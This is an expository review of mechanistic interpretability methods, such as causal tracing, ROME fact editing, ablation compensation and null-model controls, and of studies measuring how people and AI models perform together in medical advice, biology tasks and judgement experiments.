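GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing examines this in three runs:

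1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The input no longer identifies the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the activation with the saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

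The effect of the restored activation is the probability that it recovers:

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462 (an invented figure), that activation would have recovered half of the loss.

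Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points if it belonged to the last token of the subject, such as the "le" of "Needle". At that token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. Activations just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected, because the information has to reach that position eventually.

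From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the hypothesis by editing facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value Wk, which stands for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes W so that the Space Needle's key k* produces it. In simplified form, the edit is

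W_new = W + (v* − W·k*) · k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ·k*)

Multiplying W_new by k* gives v*, while any key at right angles to k* gives the same value as before. The full formula also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. On a standard test, 99.8% of the edits took effect, about as many as with the best existing methods, so a finding about models seemed to have produced a working tool.

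### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

Kim told a Stanford audience that she and her co-workers had planned to locate ethical knowledge in a model and then edit it. They checked ROME first, and those checks became the paper by Hase and colleagues.

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in that place. To test this, they traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace each one with a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

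rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Averaged traces had led ROME's designers to edit layer 6 of this model. The traces of individual facts peaked in many different places, often in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing explained almost nothing beyond the choice of layer.

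The 94.7% figure probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Nearly every edit at those other layers succeeded, so tracing also had little variation to predict there. But tracing did hardly better on a harder measure, the effect of the edit on paraphrases of the prompt. The layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and the layer and tracing together explained 30.3%.

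Perhaps replacing a fact was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they were:

- *Tracing reversal:* make the model give the answer that it gives when the subject is noisy.
- *Fact erasure:* lower the probability of "Spain".
- *Fact amplification:* raise the probability of "Spain".
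- *Fact forcing:* make the model answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy.

They tested all five kinds of edit with ROME, its successor MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained by the layer alone. The largest gain came from fact forcing, which has little practical use but resembles tracing most closely. Results were no better for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

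This refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. It also undermines the common practice of testing claims about location by editing a component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. ROME can change a fact at layers where tracing finds little sign of it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

The tracing measurements are still valid. Copying a clean activation does restore the answer, and Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. ROME also works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. Tracing therefore seems to have helped ROME's designers choose the token, though not the layer. This gives mixed support to the idea that findings about models lead to better tools, because ROME works but part of the reasoning behind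 it was wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest why edits succeed at so many layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running total, so a change at one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. One difficulty they see with this explanation is that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng's group and Hase's group both cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues on whether layers are interchangeable, Meng's for the finding that layers can change order with little effect and Hase's for the damage that arbitrary swaps cause. The editing results come from short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently.

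### Components that compensate

Instead of restoring an activation, researchers can ablate a component, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. If the behaviour survives, they may conclude that the component is unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed why that conclusion can be wrong.

One study measured the importance of each layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution, which is how much its output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The second was how far that score falls under ablation, which here means replacing the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. For most prompts and layers, the drop from ablation was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been larger, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disturb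 later layers.

The difference came from later layers. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In an invented example, an attention layer adds 2 points to the score, a later one adds 0.5, and an MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 1.5. When the first layer is ablated, the later one adds 1.8 and the MLP subtracts 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The experimenter sees a drop of only 0.3 points and underestimates the first layer, which had been adding 2.

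McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off, although the model compensates only partially. The effect occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage backups.

### Patches that open a dormant route

Patching can also make an unused component look important. Since a concept may correspond to a direction in activation space, researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction v:

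patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) · v

Here act_B is the activation on input B, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on inputs A and B extend along v. Even if the output changes as if the input had been A, this does not by itself show that the network represents the difference between A and B along v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proved that this can happen when v combines two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs.

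A small example with two activations shows how this works. Let the first be disconnected and the second dormant, with act_A = (1, 0) and act_B = (−1, 0). The output depends only on the second, so in normal operation this part of the network makes no difference between A and B. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A − p_B = √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second activation from 0 to 1, which changes the output. It does this by using a difference in the disconnected direction to switch on the dormant one. Copying all of act_A would have left the second activation at 0 and the output unchanged. When a partial patch works but the full patch fails, the partial patch may therefore be working by switching on a dormant direction.

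Inside an MLP, many directions can be disconnected, because the layer usually has far more internal activations than outputs. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a real model on a task that requires identifying who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An algorithm that searches for effective directions found one in an MLP layer, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They do not reject the method. In the same task they found another direction that further experiments confirmed, and they consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

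Their work may also explain the editing results. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights, so an edit may succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that was not involved in recalling the fact.

### The dead salmon and four kinds of failure

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signal was related to the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise yield about 50 positive results.

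*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that its authors have since revised, argues that interpretability research has the same weakness and deeper ones. It uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that a method returns for a system known to lack the mechanism it describes. The randomisation tests of saliency maps and the SAEs trained on random networks produced explanations of this kind.

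The paper includes its own demonstration, in which the researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They looked for correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive or negative. Many correlations passed the 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations.

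The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* Someone measures whether a probe can read a concept, for example, and reports that the network computes it.

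The salmon result was an estimation error, which ordinary statistical practice can prevent. The paper presents non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem, because more data of the same kind will not solve it.

Non-identifiability has two sources. The first is underspecification, where the observations fit more than one explanation, as when a lookup table and a procedure for carrying digits give the same sums. This mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as probes, attributions and SAEs, and the remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects causal methods such as ablation, and the remedy is to try more varied interventions.

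A small system in the paper's appendix illustrates overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit, meaning a set of components that produces the right output when all other components are set to 0. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all qualify. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it because the two are interchangeable.

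Intervening on one component at a time can show whether the output depends on A, B, or both. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output is 1. It would have been 0 if B alone determined the output, so that circuit is ruled out. Doing the same with B rules out A alone, which leaves only the circuit with both components. The interventions to try are obvious in this system, but finding them in a large network, where a backup may operate only on some inputs, is an unsolved problem.

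### Explanations as simplified models

To make identifiability precise, the paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that people can use to predict certain facts about the network. Researchers have to choose three things: the queries that the explanation must answer, such as what the output would be if some activation were zero; the admissible forms, such as linear probes or circuits; and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is its average error:

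L(e) = E_q[ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

C is the network together with the inputs under study, q(C) is the true answer to query q, S_e(q) is the answer according to the explanation, D is the measure of error, and E_q is the average over the queries. The best explanation has the lowest L. If its L is still high, the chosen form of explanation doesn't suit the network. If exactly one explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore, the task is identifiable. Otherwise, they should report all the explanations that fit equally well.

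For the system with A and B, three circuits have zero error if the only query is what the output will be for each input. If we add queries about setting A or B to 1, only one circuit still has zero error. Adding queries can rule out explanations that previously fitted exactly but cannot introduce new ones, so removing queries cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

Causal tracing measures a well-defined quantity, the effect of restoring an activation. If other routes through the network can perform the same function, that measurement cannot identify where the mechanism is located.

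A researcher could still choose queries or forms that favour a preferred explanation. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it requires the researcher to report the choice, so that readers can tell an assumption from a finding.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

A null model serves as a control. The simplest is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Researchers apply their whole method to the real network and to B null models, and compare a measure of success T, such as a probe's accuracy:

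p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the real network's) / (B + 1)

A small p means networks without the mechanism rarely do as well. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Suppose a probe on a trained network tells positive from negative reviews with 80% accuracy on 1,000 test sentences, half of them positive. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference is about 19 times the expected sampling error, so the result looks overwhelming. The researchers then train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights and get accuracies between 71% and 78%, with an average of 75%. None reaches 80%, so p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The result is still significant, but 25 of the 30 points above chance required no training of the network. If two of the random copies had reached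 80%, p would have been 3/21, or about 0.14, and the probe would have given no good evidence that training had added anything.

As with the SAEs trained on them, random networks can do so well because their layers preserve differences between words such as "awful" and "superb". Testing on random networks complements Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary tags, which are used to measure how much a probe can memorise.

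The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, each with 100 null models. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

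For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers contain the information too, but much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the start.

The third comparison concerned a claim that language models represent where places are in the world. A probe predicted latitude and longitude from the representations of place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null models kept the trained word representations but had random weights in the layers above. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The model learned something about geography beyond the word representations, but comparing the probe's results only with guessing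 would have greatly exaggerated how much.

The choice of null model determines what is being tested. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and comparison with a partly trained network shows whether a structure appears early or late in training. Several of these controls need no retraining and take little enough compute to use on large models. They are also useful for people who judge tools only by results, since, as the paper points out, even a benchmark of practical usefulness can produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if it lacks a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

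### One true mechanism or several useful descriptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Many researchers hope to find its real parts, and the paper quotes reviews of the field that speak of "the true, disentangled features" and of "carving neural networks at their joints". SAEs of different sizes split the same activations into coarser or finer features, which looks like a failure only if one expects a single right answer. In biology, one researcher may study a neuron's firing and another the ion channels that make it fire, and both describe a mechanism. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging descriptions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

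The Dead Salmons paper takes the same practical approach but does not require researchers to give up the search for a true algorithm. Those who want to find it still need evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters to them too. Once researchers have fixed the queries, the admissible forms and the measure of error, which explanation fits best is objective.

Several descriptions are acceptable when they work at different levels or serve different purposes, but not when they contradict each other about the same intervention. "A alone produces the output" and "B alone produces the output" predict different outputs when someone sets A to 1, and in the example both are wrong. A monitoring tool built on either explanation would miss half of the system.

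### A logic of inference from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced similar problems for decades. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, turn that experience into a set of principles. They first warn that every result depends on how researchers measured it. They then ask whether the chosen object, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is the right level for studying the behaviour, and whether the network uses the information found there. They also ask what the component does beyond having some effect, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models.

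In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one, so its effect overstates the region's own role in singing.

A study of mice shows one way to learn how components depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a movement it has learned to delay, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex become active in preparation. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might do so redundantly, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not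 have shown this, just as ablating one layer of a language model may not reveal which other layer takes over its function.

Hu and colleagues intend researchers to revisit the principles rather than complete them once in order, since a later result may show that the researchers began at the wrong level. For example, an SAE's individual features may change from one training run to the next while the larger subspace they span stays much the same, which would make the subspace the better object to study.

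Researchers can use the statistical framework to check whether a result could have come from a system without the mechanism and whether other explanations fit it equally well. The principles from neuroscience help them decide which experiment to do next. Both proposals are position papers, and neither tests whether following its advice leads to better explanations or tools.

The Dead Salmons paper also lists three cases its framework does not cover. The first is exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. The second is any system that researchers cannot describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs, which may include an agent that browses a constantly changing web. The third is the study of usability, which examines what people understand rather than how faithfully an explanation matches the network. An explanation could pass every test against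 null models, be the only one that fits, and still mislead readers about what the model will do.

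## Why a model tested alone does not predict results with people

A chatbot that does well on medical questions is of little use to a patient who leaves out a symptom or picks the wrong suggestion from a list. Tests of the model alone miss these problems, so researchers who study models "with humans", as Kim proposed, measure how well the person and the AI perform together.

### Three arms and complementary performance

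The most informative design gives the same tasks to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people using the AI. Researchers can then test for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Many studies compare only people with and without AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people in such studies can do better with AI just by accepting every answer from an AI that is more accurate than they are, and that it is then unclear why they should take part, legal and ethical reasons aside.

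Suppose a doctor and an AI each classify the same 100 scans. The doctor alone is right on 70 and the AI alone on 80. Both are right on 60 scans, only the AI on 20, only the doctor on 10, and neither on the last 10. When they disagree, the doctor sees both answers and chooses one. The number of correct final answers is

T = B + r · A + s · D

where B is the number of scans that both get right, A the number that only the AI gets right, and D the number that only the doctor gets right. The doctor accepts the AI's answer on a share r of the A scans and keeps their own on a share s of the D scans. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.7, then T = 60 + 10 + 7 = 77. The pair beats the doctor but not the AI, because the doctor corrected 7 of the AI's errors and overruled 10 of its correct answers. With s at 0.7, r would have to exceed 0.65 for the pair to beat both.

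Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong, which corresponds to high values of r and s. We cannot calculate r, s or even the best possible result from the solo scores. Suppose that, out of 100 scans, a doctor is right on 70 and an AI is right on 80. They could both be right on as many as 70 of the scans or as few as 50. Perfect choices between their answers would give 80 correct answers if the overlap is 70, the same as the AI alone, and 100 if the overlap is 50. In a conversation, the two may also reach an answer that neither would have given alone, so the result can fall outside the formula's range.

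### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled studies that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes from 74 papers dated January 2020 to June 2023. To compare results on different scales, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

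On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (a difference of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This loss may be slightly overstated because the baseline was chosen after seeing the scores, and chance partly determines which of the two scores higher.

The results behind this average vary widely. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it gained 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain was not, and it is based on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine parts that an AI can do as well or better. In most of the decision experiments,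 by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

Who was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used an AI with 73% accuracy and the same interface for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also judge better when to trust the AI, which in the example means that their r and s are higher. This fits the results, though the meta-analysis did not test it.

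*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. The pattern is the same, although the studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Errors by the agents could also have affected the figures, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different family of models, largely agreed with the first, but the two could share mistakes.

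One possible design principle, found in both reviews, is to divide the task and give the AI only the parts it does better. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so this needs a direct test. The 2024 review included only three experiments that divided the work, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

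### Medical advice for the public

The meta-analyses measure how much performance is lost when people and AI work together, but not where in the interaction the loss occurs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss through individual conversations. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, in which the reader has, for example, a persistent headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

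The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing an action than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

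The transcripts show two points at which correct conditions disappeared. The table gives the percentage of cases with at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

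Much of the first drop probably came from missing information. The researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message described only part of the scenario. In seven of these, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The second drop came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

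Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring, because an answer needed only one correct condition and a longer list is more likely to include one. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, and scores on it dropped much less.

Adam Mahdi, who leads the Oxford group, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. The models also contributed to the problem by giving inconsistent advice. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

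A developer could not have foreseen these problems from exam questions. The team tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to users' results. On some topics, models scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of their users gave a correct answer.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar problem outside medicine. The study turned 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations, and collected answers from people alone, two models alone, and people using the models. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. Users left out parts of a question, which made both models less accurate, but they also caught some of the models'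 mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

How researchers test a model alone also affects how closely its accuracy matches that of its users. The two differed by 21 points on average when the models had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 when they could answer freely. Even with free answers, a model's accuracy on a question correlated only about 0.45 with its users' accuracy on the same question. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether users had first tried the question themselves. This is the most direct evidence that people's accuracy with a model cannot be worked out from the model's accuracy alone and people's unaided accuracy.

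### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues found that simulated users, which a developer might use in place of people, did not match real participants. In 300 conversations, a second language model played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted one of the three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants. Their choices were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

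A simulation whose scores were too high by a constant amount could still be useful for showing which scenarios are hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts real participants' scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants did too. For choosing an action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, with margins of error that included zero, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios real participants would find hard.

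Other simulations have done better by using data from real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations between people and models about maths problems and writing documents. Ratings from simulated users based on profiles of real ones, including their background and writing style, had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings of the assistants. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their data, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions by 22 to 26 points.

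A simulator may also represent some users better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who dealt with an AI agent in a retail task. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and of African American Vernacular English. It also underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Developers can use simulated users to find obvious faults cheaply, but they need real users to check the results.

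### Trials with newer models

The models in the Oxford trial are long out of date, but a member of the team says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Several recent tests report serious mistakes, but they did not involve users. A University of Nebraska Medical Center page, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describes one in which OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems, and all three made major safety errors. These results are reasons for caution, but they cannot show whether the gap between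 models' performance alone and with users has narrowed.

The closest evidence comes from biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little laboratory experience difficult problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. This was a far better result than in the Oxford trial, but the tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the larger benefit to better models. The models alone still often did better than the novices using them.

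*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to models helped novices grow cells and get further through the experimental steps, but people who used the models more did not perform better. People who are struggling may ask for help more often, so this does not prove that heavier use is pointless. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may overstate how useful the models are to untrained people, and that better-trained users might have benefited more.

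*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial in which 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit. The trial also did not test the model alone, so it cannot show whether the clinicians failed to use good advice or the advice added little.

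The gap therefore persisted with models from mid-2025, at least in biology. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with models from late 2026, and it is still unclear whether patients do better with them.

### How people and models change each other

A three-arm study usually treats the person and the AI as fixed, but using an AI can change a person's own judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

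The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias. Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional network on these participants' 5,000 answers. On new faces, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

Training can amplify a bias in this way because it rewards a network for matching its labels. Suppose 53% of the labels are "sad", but the labels are unrelated to the faces. A network that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%, of the labels. One that always answered "sad" would match 53%. When the researchers trained a network on labels of this kind, it answered "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels and switched only 3% of them, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. The participants' answers fell between these two cases, since they were biased and often wrong.

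In the next stage, 50 new people judged the faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before seeing any of its answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once the network's answers were shown after each judgement, the share of "more sad" in people's initial judgements rose to 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials and 61.4% in the last. They made these judgements before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying that answer.

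For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. Participants who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then saw these participants' answers and showed no significant change from their own baseline (51.5% compared with 50.6%).

The people in this human-only chain had seen less biased answers, so the comparison alone does not show that people trust an AI more than a person. To separate the two causes, the researchers told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that people's answers came from an AI. In the last block, the first group chose "more sad" 55.3% of the time and the second group 54.6%. Both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the 61.4%. The belief also strongly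 affected how often participants immediately changed their minds. When the answers really came from people, participants switched in 11% of disagreements if they knew this, and in 32% if they thought the answers came from an AI.

Two further experiments extended the finding. In the first, people estimated what share of moving dots was going right. An algorithm that overestimated the share made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. The two had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In the second, people briefly viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

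Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, although they did not test the full loop by training a second network on the altered judgements. They also leave open how long the effect lasts. Still, the results suggest that using an AI system can change a person's unaided score, for better or worse. A single-session test may therefore miss a tool's later effects.

People might also learn when an AI is reliable, but they seldom get the chance in experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they were right. Studies that gave this feedback tended to have better results from people and AI together. The association is tentative, but it suggests that some of the average loss comes from testing people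 who are new to the AI.

### Are such studies worth the trouble?

Experiments with people are slow. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and the paper came out in February 2026. But such experiments need not be very expensive. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting staff, computing and the platform's fees. A trial in working clinics costs far more, so it makes sense to begin with written scenarios, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and to move on to patients only with the systems that succeed.

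Results also vary widely between studies. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which compared people working with a model against the better of the two alone, chance differences between samples could not explain 98% of the variation in losses and gains. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular product will perform. Much of the variation comes from differences in tasks, users and ways of working together, and a developer who tests only the model will discover their effects after release.

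Some of these conclusions will become outdated sooner than others. The percentages from the Oxford trial come from three old models and ten scenarios, and the average losses in the meta-analyses depend on the tasks and systems that researchers happened to choose. Even the direction of the gap could change. The arithmetic point that two solo scores do not determine the joint score should still hold, as should the finding that information can be lost both on its way to the model and on its way back. Training on noisy labels should also continue to amplify bias, because this follows from how such training works, although the size of the effect will differ from one system to another.

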